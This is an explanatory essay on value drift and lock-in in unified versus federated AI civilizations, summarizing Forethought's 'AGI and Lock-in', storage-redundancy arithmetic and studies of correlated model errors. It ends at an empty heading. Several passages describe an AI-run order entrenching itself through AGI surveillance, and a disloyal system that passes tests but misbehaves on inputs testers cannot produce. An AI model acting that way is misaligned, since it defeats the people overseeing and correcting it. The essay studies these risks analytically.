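# Value Drift in Unified and Federated Long-Lived AI Civilizations

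## What do value drift, unified and federated mean for an AI civilization?

Value drift is a change in the values guiding a civilization's decisions that its earlier members would not endorse even after informed reflection. "Values" here means the aims and moral standards, written or unwritten, that a society uses to decide what to do. The values of human societies have changed a good deal within a few centuries, and nobody has had much power to prevent it. A civilization governed mostly by artificial intelligence might have that power and might also last for millions of years.

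How an AI civilization organizes itself could affect what happens to its values. In a unified civilization, a single decision-making system has the final say everywhere. A federated civilization consists of self-governing members that keep their own values under some shared, enforced rules. People usually worry that a unified civilization would preserve its founders' moral errors along with everything else, and that rivalry between the members of a federation would erode the founding values.

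### Where the question came from

The economist Robin Hanson reached an early version of the problem while studying why we see no aliens. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of interstellar colonization in which colonists' values vary or mutate, each colony acts as it likes, and empty star systems go to whoever arrives first. Under those assumptions, the fastest spreaders end up holding the frontier, whatever the first settlers wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined selection among humanity's own descendants in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi counts both papers among the few extended treatments of an "evolutionary future", one that competition steers in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

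Later writers worried about nearly the opposite, that values might stop changing altogether. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to keep values fixed for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

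AI might allow values to persist in a way that history seemed to rule out. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes three limits on anyone who has wanted to control the future: they die, they cannot precisely determine the next generation's values, and they cannot set up institutions that will reliably represent them afterwards. Artificial minds need not die, and people can copy them and design their goals. It is hard to know how much each difference matters. On death, for instance, Finnveden and colleagues cite two findings that suggest different answers. Bryan Caplan judged succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

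An AI's design can also either slow value drift or speed it up. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik notes that humans cannot copy themselves exactly or return to an earlier brain state, which partly explains why their institutions have failed to keep their values fixed. But software goals are far easier to edit than human ones, so Tomasik expects AGI to speed up drift unless there is a vigorous effort to preserve those goals.

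### Drift and endorsed change

Many people use "value drift" for any change in values. The entry on *value drift* at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, includes changes arising from "personal growth". By that definition, a civilization drifts whenever learning changes its values. The narrower definition excludes endorsed change, which is a change in values that comes from learning or reflection and that the earlier holders would accept.

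What happened to the amendments that the United States added to its Constitution after the Civil War is a fairly clear case of drift. They promised equal protection of the law and forbade states to deny the vote on grounds of race, and for a time they worked. The historian Eric Foner, in *The Supreme Court and the History of Reconstruction* (2012), describes how the Supreme Court then narrowed them. Its *Slaughter-House* decision of 1873 read the Fourteenth Amendment so narrowly that many of the people who had drafted and voted on it protested. *United States v. Cruikshank* limited it further and, as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *United States v. Cruikshank (1875)* records, weakened federal enforcement. By 1900 the Court was defending another narrow reading by citing the "known condition of affairs" behind the Amendment, and Foner observes that it took its account of those conditions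 from *Slaughter-House*. The amendments stayed in the Constitution throughout, but for a long period they had no effect on how Black people in the South lived.

The case is useful because the drafters protested, and it is rare to have the earlier holders of a value on record objecting to what their successors did with it. But the values the drafters started from are unclear. Foner also stresses that the amendments were compromises between factions with ambivalent views on racial equality, and that few historians believe a single intent lay behind them. We can be confident that many drafters rejected the Court's reading, but much less confident about where a faithful reading would have led.

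The abolition of slavery is an example of endorsed change. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious slave-ship captain who had no scruples about the trade. He came to look back on it in horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes an organized group that formed in the late 1780s to convince the British authorities to abolish the country's slave trade.

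Crediting this to argument alone would oversimplify it. *Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) finds that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, were largely ineffective in the American abolitionist movement. So "reflection" has to include what people learn when others confront them and when they see new social arrangements at work, as well as weighing principles in private.

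Approval after the fact is weak evidence that a change in values was good. Newton approved of the change in his values, but converts to a cult approve of theirs too. The definition therefore depends on what the earlier holders would accept if they knew more, which nobody can test once they are dead. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI and institutions together, argues that guarding against harmful drift requires some stance on which values are better. One criterion it offers is that a new value improves on an old one if it repairs an error or omission in the old one.

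Abolition easily passes this test. The people who gutted the Reconstruction amendments also thought they were correcting an error, and Foner describes a consensus among whites, in the United States and abroad, that Reconstruction had been a serious mistake. But their judgment was not "informed", because it relied on a history of the period that W. E. B. Du Bois refuted in 1935 and that later historians have thoroughly repudiated. Telling drift from endorsed change often depends on facts of this kind, which may take generations to establish.

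### Lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event before which the long-run outcome for some feature of civilization is notably uncertain, and after which far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. These are the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like this one. Values are locked in across a whole civilization when all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

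In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it depends on who is able to make the change, which is often hard to specify. For example, if AI rulers were designed to dislike amending the constitution, they could amend it but never would, so it is unclear whether change would count as impossible. MacAskill raises the same objection, arguing that rulers who could change society but will not are among the central cases the term should cover. A definition based on the probability of change avoids this problem.

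The probabilistic definition has its own problems. MacAskill notes that there is no sharp threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so lock-in differs only by degree from ordinary dependence on past events. A worse problem, which Finnveden and colleagues concede, is that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind.

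A society can drift first and then lock in the result, so lock-in is not simply the opposite of drift. Lock-in can also happen without a unified order. In one of the paper's examples, many independent groups send colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, which locks in disunity.

### One order, a federation or separate powers

A unified civilization is also called a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. So could a moral code, if everyone followed it and it were prescriptive enough to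 coordinate the whole society. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A singleton "need not be monolithic", as Bostrom puts it, and might contain any number of groups pursuing their own goals, so it is easy to mistake for a federation. For example, people whose province had run its own affairs for a thousand years would feel that they governed themselves. Three tests help to tell the two structures apart.

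*Federalism as an institutional doctrine* (Da Silva, 2023) treats federalism as a way of allocating final authority, an answer to "who can decide what when". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), the central legislature in a unitary state can typically revoke local powers at will, while in a federation a constitution usually protects the division of powers, and neither level of government can change that division alone. David Hume's plan for a perfect commonwealth gave local legislatures several powers but let the central bodies overrule them in every case, so the encyclopedia's entry does not class it as federal. By the same reasoning, a singleton with active provinces is not federated if its center can always overrule them.

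The next question is what the members enforce in common. A federation has at least a shared floor, the small set of rules that every member must obey. Immanuel Kant proposed a "federation" of free states to secure peace, but it would have had no coercive power over them, so it counts here as separate powers, meaning several independent powers with no common enforcement.

The last test is whether members can leave. Lawful exit is typical of a confederation, a looser union whose centre has only the powers its members delegate to it. The North American states before 1787 formed one, and many scholars would class the European Union as another, though it has several federal features. Exit matters because if members can escape a rule by leaving, it binds only those who prefer to stay.

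| Structure | Who has the final say? | What is enforced in common? | Can members leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | One order, on everything; local powers are on loan | Whatever that order decides | Only if it lets them |
| Federated | Members on their own affairs, common institutions on a protected list | The shared floor | Usually not by their own decision alone |
| Confederal | Members, often with a veto | What members have delegated | Typically yes |
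| Separate powers | Each power for itself | Nothing | There is nothing to leave |

Unified and federated are positions on a scale, and a civilization can move along it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that federations often become somewhat more centralized through the rulings of the federal court that settles disputes over who may decide what. If a federation's centre could overpower any member and reinterpret its own limits, the federation would be close to a singleton on Bostrom's definition, whatever its charter said.

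### Copying errors and founding mistakes

A copying error is a departure from the values a civilization's founders recorded or intended. A founding mistake is a fault in those original values, so copying them perfectly preserves it. For example, if the founders left some class of beings out of moral consideration, a civilization that copied their values perfectly would also leave those beings out.

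*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction for single AI systems between goal drift, in which a system's objectives change as it learns, and proxy gaming, in which the system pursues an imperfect stand-in for its true goal. The stand-in is hard to classify because its designers meant something better. But once it is in the founding record, it behaves like a founding mistake, because all the copies will agree with each other.

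Copying errors can also occur in the first copy. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave language-model agents value profiles drawn from a survey of real people and had them hold repeated discussions. More than half of the 1,200 personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2 to 7 per cent drifted later. Someone who measured only drift would have correctly judged most of the agents stable, but would have missed that many of them were expressing values they had not been assigned.

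Values can also drift when their text is preserved exactly. The Fourteenth Amendment lost much of its force while its wording stayed the same. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that concepts such as "helpfulness" change their meaning as the world changes, and that AI systems cause some of that change. Helpfulness means something different once AI-generated misinformation is widespread.

Copying errors and founding mistakes need different remedies, and a structure that is good at correcting one may be worse at correcting the other. A unified civilization has one standard, so it can compare its copies and restore any that differ, unless a common-cause failure (one fault that corrupts many copies at once) has affected most of them. Comparison doesn't help with a founding mistake, because every copy shares it. Assadi suggests resetting drifted AI systems to an earlier state. This would undo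 a copying error, but it would also bring back a founding mistake and anything else the systems had since learned to reject.

Members of a federation differ on purpose, so a neighbour's disagreement is weak evidence that a member has miscopied its own values, though it may be better evidence of a founding mistake. Bostrom observes that flourishing societies can serve as models for reform in a bad one, a protection that a bad singleton would lack. A good singleton, however, might deliberately keep varied societies within itself. The federation is most vulnerable in its shared floor, because a founding mistake there reaches every member.

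### Three measures of drift

How much a civilization has changed depends on what one measures. The most obvious measure is how far each member has moved from its starting values. Others are how far members have moved apart and whether the original values survive anywhere.

An invented example shows how easily these measures can differ. Ten members all begin at 50 on a hundred-point scale of how much weight they give to individual liberty. If all ten stand at 70 a thousand years later, each has moved 20 points, no gap has opened between them, and the original value is gone. If five stand at 70 and five at 30, each has again moved 20 points, but the two camps are now 40 points apart. If nine stand at 70 and one has stayed at 50, the average movement is 18 points, only slightly less than before, but one member still holds the original value and it might spread again from there. In a unified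 civilization the first and third measures nearly coincide, because once the governing order has moved, the old values may survive in an archive or a minority but no longer determine any decisions.

All three measures record change of any kind, so they can't show whether the move from 50 to 70 was drift or endorsed change. Judging that requires the test of informed reflection.

These measures also mislead unless they weight each member by how much it controls. Tomasik distinguishes drift in individual goals from a shift in the distribution of values. A civilization might have five members fixed at 30 and five fixed at 70, and the second group might grow until it controls 99 per cent of the resources. No member's values have changed, the gap between the groups is the same, and every original value survives, but the civilization now makes very different decisions.

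## Could a single AI-run order keep its values for millions of years?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, the Forethought paper that also supplied the probabilistic definition of lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a single AI-run order could probably keep its values for millions of years if it wanted to and nobody could stop it. They focus on what would be feasible once AGI exists and say little about whether anyone would choose to do it. They assume that the order starts with military and economic dominance that nobody can contest, so the argument applies most directly to a unified civilization.

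### The argument step by step

The order first needs a record of its values detailed enough to settle cases its founders never thought of. Written documents do this poorly. For example, nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. The paper proposes storing whole minds instead. One option is a whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of a particular person's brain, which people could consult long after that person's death. Without emulation, the founders could teach an AGI concepts such as "preserving democracy" by going through a great many edge cases with it, and then save the AGI.

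Computers can copy a digital mind exactly and repair small storage errors by comparing copies. An earthquake might destroy every copy in one building, so the order would keep others across the Earth, and eventually in space, and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Someone also has to act on the recorded values. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials with wishes of their own, which is one of several reasons why states have fallen. An AI-run order could give every essential job to AGI systems that share its goals. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably, which is known as the alignment problem, but the paper argues that a dominant order would face an easier version of it than AI developers do today. Human-level systems would be enough. The order could ban rival systems, so its own would not have to be competitive,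 and it could put enormous effort into understanding how they work. Their values would also only have to be close to the founders' values, since one imperfect handover to a mind that never dies may be better than an endless series of imperfect handovers between generations. That seems right, but the order would then also preserve the gap between the founders' values and those of the first copy.

Learning is harder to deal with. A system that runs part of a civilization has to learn new facts and methods, and it is hard to be sure that this will never change its values. Human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AGI's values may be too. If so, the order couldn't protect them the way it could protect goals stored in a separate file. The authors therefore allow that individual systems might sometimes drift, and ask how the institution as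 a whole could avoid drifting with them.

Their main answer is to consult the original stored mind. When a new kind of case comes up, or the stakes are high, the order starts a fresh copy of that mind, tells it only what it needs to judge the case, and asks for a ruling. The copy has had no time to drift, but the briefing might still sway it, so the order would start several copies, give each the evidence and arguments in a different sequence, and let them discuss the result. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others. To remove drift that is effectively random, the order could have many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge the case independently, then follow the majority.

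Most work would not need this much care. Systems with routine jobs could be reset periodically to a tested state. Systems that need a long memory would be supervised by others that had experienced less. The order would keep testing all of them in simulated situations, including crises in which a single system plays a pivotal role. The paper acknowledges that repeatedly resetting and testing minds might be a moral catastrophe if those minds matter morally, but sets the question aside because unscrupulous rulers might use these methods anyway.

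The order also has to stay in power. With AGIs doing every essential job, a strike by everyone else would not bring it down, and rebels would have to organize under surveillance. The paper estimates what that surveillance might cost. In 2022, eight advanced AI chips could be rented for about $10 an hour. Together they probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain, and computing has been getting cheaper for decades. One AI watcher for every person would therefore use only a small fraction of a rich AI economy's capacity. The paper suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the order could stop others from amassing very destructive weapons or leaving to settle parts of space it did not control. People might still be able to change the system by permitted routes such as voting. The only outside threat the paper does not rule out is an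 alien civilization, which could be as powerful as the order when they first meet.

### How sure the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storing values and about holding power "solid". They are less sure about aligning AGI systems with the chosen values and keeping them aligned as they learn. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Even so, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

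Their confidence also depends on the timescale. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could last that long while stagnating completely, and would then have little need to learn. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and would leave more time for unpredictable physical events and for meeting aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they are more confident that the probability of its being possible is at least 20 per cent. The probability that anyone will build one may be far lower.

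### What redundancy can do

The claim about storage is the easiest to check with numbers. In an online discussion of the Forethought paper, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra space it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1 per cent chance of any error. Finnveden started from a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, or roughly one accidental flip per bit every 180 million years. In Finnveden's calculation, the machine stores several copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value.

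With one copy, a bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years unchanged. With three copies, a petabyte would still pick up about a million errors. With five, the petabyte has about a 99.99 per cent chance of remaining perfect. To cover accidents that destroy a whole site, Finnveden assumed five separate sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of loss on any day, and calculated a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one would be working at all times. Five copies at each of five sites makes 25 petabytes in all.

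The daily repair matters as much as the number of copies. Because the machine fixes flipped copies every day, the vote fails only if three of the five flip on the same day. Without repair, nearly all the copies would flip at some point over a billion years, and the vote would be worthless.

Trammell wondered whether a civilization that used 24/25 of its storage for backups would be at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it would if it protected everything, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little storage.

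Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the claim about storage and is worried enough to have proposed countermeasures. These include adding random noise to an AI ruler's internal settings and restarting the ruler at regular intervals. Finnveden and colleagues also recommend restarts, but as a way to preserve values. A restart returns a mind to its original values but also interrupts its hold on power. Restarts would therefore end a lock-in only if somebody else were ready to take over during the interruption.

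The same arithmetic applies to judgments. Suppose that each copy of a stored judge gets a case wrong with probability *p*, that the copies err independently, and that there are only two possible verdicts. With an odd number *n* of copies, the majority is wrong when more than half of them are:

P(wrong) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* copies err. With *p* = 0.01 and three copies, the probability that a majority errs is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. With five copies it is about 0.00001. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30.

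If a common-cause failure also makes every copy wrong with probability *c* = 0.001 per case, the overall error rate becomes *c* + (1 − *c*) × P(wrong), which cannot fall below *c*.

| Copies voting | Error rate if copies err independently | Error rate with a common-cause failure of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.0010003 |

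An order that judged one important case a day for a million years would judge about 365 million cases. If errors were independent, five copies would get about 3,600 wrong, and eleven copies would probably get none wrong. With the common-cause failure, the order would get about 365,000 wrong however many copies it used. It could reverse many of these mistakes later. The dangerous ones are those that change how it judges later cases, such as by setting a precedent or altering the judges.

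In practice, voters' errors are usually partly correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this by giving each voter a hidden score that is partly its own and partly shared by all voters. A voter errs when its score falls below a threshold. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where *p* is each voter's probability of error, ρ is the correlation between scores, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When ρ = 1, this limit is *p* itself, so voting gains nothing. When *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.0005, so even an unlimited number of these voters would do worse than three independent voters with the same error rate.

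### How often separate minds make the same mistake

The Forethought paper acknowledges that error correction assumes independent errors. It treats this assumption as reasonable for small hardware faults, but notes that no way of arranging data inside a computer will protect the data if a meteor hits the computer. Whether minds make independent errors of interpretation is a separate question, and the best-known evidence on it comes from software engineering.

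In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses whichever output the majority of the programs produce. It can only be very reliable if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on the same million inputs as the others and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

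Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

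About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs, and each shared fault they had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either fault. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone, and when they asked the programmers what had been difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

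They had tested one small program, mostly written by people with little professional experience, so they concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that it is useless.

AI systems make shared mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against an expected 115. Shape of Code's breakdown by language shows at least two programs failing together on more than 420 inputs in each of the three, so almost the same set of inputs must have caused failures in every language. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups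 never failed. If the failures had been independent, however, the average for a group of three would have been less than one.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had largely ruled out the specification as the cause. For a civilization trying to preserve its values, ambiguity is the more worrying explanation, because a founding charter is bound to be vaguer than a specification for a radar program, and every copy of the judge would read the same charter.

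Answering legal questions is a closer comparison to reading a charter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

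A panel that decides by majority vote can do worse than its best member because voting amplifies whatever most members already think. If each judge has a 60 per cent chance of choosing a tempting wrong answer, three independent judges reach the wrong verdict about 65 per cent of the time, and five do so about 68 per cent of the time. Making the judges more capable may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

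None of these experiments used copies of a single stored mind, the method Finnveden and colleagues propose. Such copies have even more in common than two models from the same developer, so they are likely to share errors more often. Briefing the copies differently would help with mistakes that depend on how someone presents a case, but not with those that come from the mind itself.

### Keeping the record and misreading it

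Error correction guarantees that a stored mind will be the same in a million years, but not that it will apply its values as the founders would have wanted in a world they never saw. Most goals refer to other concepts, and the Forethought paper says it is unclear what happens to a goal when those concepts change. Suppose a civilization is founded on one vote for each person, and its members later learn to merge two minds into one and separate them again after a year. The stored mind has no settled view on how many votes this makes. To form one, it has to learn a lot about merged minds, and what it learns may change what it cares about.

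The paper lists three signs that a judge has drifted while learning about a case. The judge may flatly contradict the original values. A less-informed copy of the judge, given a short and faithful summary of the judge's conclusions, may be sure that the judge has broken a rule it was never supposed to break. Or the verdict may depend on something that shouldn't matter by the judge's own standards, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

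Order-dependence looks like a good sign that something has gone wrong, but the test with the less-informed copy is much less reliable. If someone had given the young John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later turned against the trade, a fair summary of his later views, he might well have rejected them, and the test would have classed a change he came to endorse as drift. The paper acknowledges that its methods can suppress changes that come from reflection and learning as well as changes that nobody wants, and expresses the hope that many institutions would choose to allow the former. To do so, an order has to tell the two kinds of change apart, and a vote among copies that haven't yet learned anything can't do that.

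The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the discussion of the Forethought paper. He imagined a civilization that has locked in the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and that fills space with matter designed to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs then finds an argument for a design that seems twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but it convinces the other AIs because it exploits a flaw in how they all reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. The error goes through even though every copy of the values is intact and every judge sincerely applies them, because the judges share the flaw and all vote the same way.

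Finnveden broadly agreed, saying that a civilization that wants to keep thinking about its values will face an open question about whether its thinking is correct. It can repeat the thinking under many conditions and have many people and AIs review the arguments. His best guess was that a competent and open-minded civilization with plenty of time would eventually get things right, at least where there is a right answer. He was more pessimistic about one attached to its current views. But these checks only catch a flaw if some of the conditions or reviewers are free of it, and in Dai's example none are.

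According to Forethought, an institution afraid of drift could also stop its AIs from considering troublesome arguments and choose a safe but second-best option whenever it has to decide. It could even halt philosophy altogether and, with enough power, prevent everyone else from doing it too. In the extreme case, it could stop technological progress and most other social change, so that its founders would already have considered every case that came up.

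This would probably work for a while, but it would sacrifice a great deal. A civilization that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. When Dai asked how anyone could filter out dangerous reasoning, Finnveden suggested giving most AIs narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering and letting none do anything resembling ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that an order could ban philosophy while keeping technology, because working out how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also argued that calling lock-in feasible means little if achieving it would mean losing 99 per cent of the future's potential value.

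I think Dai is right about this. The argument is strongest for a stagnant civilization, as the paper's confidence levels reflect, which is the kind fewest people would want to preserve. The paper also allows that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue it could keep the values they happened to start with.

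### Tomasik's and Hanson's doubts

Tomasik is more sceptical that an order could preserve its goals, because he doubts that a future civilization will have a single goal to preserve. It may consist of many interacting systems, as human economies and ecosystems do, with no overall goal written down anywhere. Even a world government's values would then keep changing as the society beneath it changed. A government could try to impose one set of values on everyone, and he thinks this would be easier with software than it was for past totalitarian states, because the rulers could edit rebellious impulses out of the code.

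Tomasik also worries about AI systems that improve themselves, and quotes an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a system rewrites itself a billion times and each rewrite carries its own small risk of corrupting its goals, it is practically certain to go wrong eventually unless that risk is extremely small. With a risk of one in a billion per rewrite, the original goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion. Yudkowsky's solution is for the system to prove that each change is safe before making it. Tomasik thinks this would be extremely difficult for the kind of learning systems that seem most likely to lead to AGI, because their workings are often hard to interpret. He suspects there is a basic trade-off between being easy to prove things about and being able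 to learn without limit.

He also thinks that keeping a human in charge of big decisions doesn't solve this. Voters already struggle to understand their own societies, and even a group of people would have little hope of following a galaxy-wide network of minds that think faster and know far more. A stored founder would have the same problem, waking up to judge a world that had been developing for a million years.

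The Forethought paper partly answers these points. A dominant order could design its systems to have a clear common goal, instead of letting one emerge. It would have no serious rivals, so it would not have to hurry. It could upgrade its AI in small steps, with many testers examining each slightly stronger successor, or it could stop upgrading. But the paper concedes that testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well except on inputs it can recognise and testers cannot produce, such as events that take too long to simulate. The paper suggests supervising systems closely whenever something unprecedented happens and using tools that reveal what a system is thinking, though it acknowledges that how well such tools would work on future AGI is very uncertain.

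Tomasik does see reasons why values might eventually be preserved. An agent that cares about its goals has a strong incentive to protect them, and stability, once achieved, tends to last. He compares the process to a golf ball that rolls at random until it drops into a hole. Still, he leans towards thinking that preservation is pretty hard. He also expects that, if it ever happens, values will already have drifted so far that the ones preserved may be almost completely alien to us.

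MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argued that immortal AGI could let whoever controls it fix their values indefinitely. Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that immortality is nowhere near enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle last forever, but their values often change a great deal. Software is also immortal, yet it "consistently rots". Some people expect AGIs to keep their values in a separate, protected module, but Hanson thinks there are many good reasons to doubt this.

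The comparison with firms and nations seems weak to me, because they consist of people who age, leave and have aims of their own, and nobody can restart them from a saved copy. The comparison with software is better. Even if a program stays the same, the machines, data and other programs around it change, and it eventually stops working unless its owners alter it. Stored values could fail in the same way even if every bit were preserved. This is a good objection to the claim that old values will keep guiding a changing world, but not to the claim that an order can store them.

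Hanson also doubts that any one power will be able to impose its values on everyone. He says MacAskill offers only one scenario that seems remotely capable of producing such a power, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of humanity combined, and he considers it unlikely. *AGI and Lock-in* does not depend on this scenario. It argues that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could agree to set up the institution together, although it regards reaching such an agreement as a much larger obstacle than the economic cost.

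The two sides hold similar views on aliens. Hanson expects competition from other civilizations in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is not at issue, but a billion years is still a thousand times longer than a million. In a 2018 post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson had already conceded that AIs with small, modular, redundantly stored values might suffer much less from internal drift than humans do, though competition and shifts in influence would still change which values prevail. On that view, protecting values inside each mind is only part of the problem, and the rest depends on whether a single order really has final control.

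### One interpreter or several

An order that keeps its values in stored minds has to decide who gives the authoritative interpretation of those values. The Forethought paper tentatively predicts that an institution with complex goals would prefer a central interpreter, as far as distance and communication delays allow. The centre could devote large resources to getting each interpretation right. Other systems would only need to be motivated to do what the centre would want, which supervisors can check more easily than whether a system has absorbed a whole set of values. These systems would ask for guidance on unfamiliar cases. Where the values are ambiguous, a single ruling would let everyone coordinate, whereas separate interpreters might come to hold slightly different values and fight over them.

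The paper acknowledges that this creates a single point of failure, and suggests having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result. How much that would help depends on how differently the interpreters are built. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems and measured how much voting improved reliability. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30 per cent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of instructions, which suggests that interpreters built on different models would fail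 much more independently than copies of one model given different instructions.

Mixing models reduces shared errors but doesn't come close to eliminating them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though often by no more than two answers in a hundred. The largest reduction, 4.3 wrong answers per hundred, came on Humanity's Last Exam, an especially hard test. On that test the diverse groups also gave slightly fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered.

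A civilization would face much the same choice. If it used differently built interpreters, it would make fewer confident mistakes, but the interpreters would fail to agree on a reading more often, probably especially on the hardest questions.

A unified civilization could deliberately build varied interpreters of its founding record instead of relying on identical copies. But one authority would still choose the designs, the training material and the text of the record, and a mistake in any of these could affect every interpreter at once. Federation members that develop their own systems are more likely to avoid this. They lose that advantage if they all use the same company's model to read their charters, because they then effectively share one interpreter.

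A federation cannot correct errors just by having its members vote on what is right. Voting reduces error when all the voters are trying to answer the same question, and members with different values are often answering different ones. They could usefully vote on what one of the minimum rules they share means. They could also check whether another member has misread its own charter, and a checker that reasons differently from that member is more helpful than a copy of it.

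Most of the feasibility argument also applies to each member of a federation. Each could store its founders' minds, restart them and test its systems, but none would have uncontested power. In the discussion of the Forethought paper, Finnveden gave a non-trivial probability to a world of several powers becoming stable anyway. The powers might agree to set up a lasting compromise institution, or each might stabilise itself and interact with the others in predictable ways, for instance because holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. He said he had not tried to argue for this in detail.

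When differently built interpreters disagree, the civilization at least knows it has a problem. It could then follow the Forethought paper's advice for dilemmas and choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best, while it keeps looking for an answer. In the same case, a centre that relied on identical copies might get a quick, unanimous verdict and be unable to tell from the vote whether that verdict was wrong.

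## How long have unitary and federal institutions kept their values?

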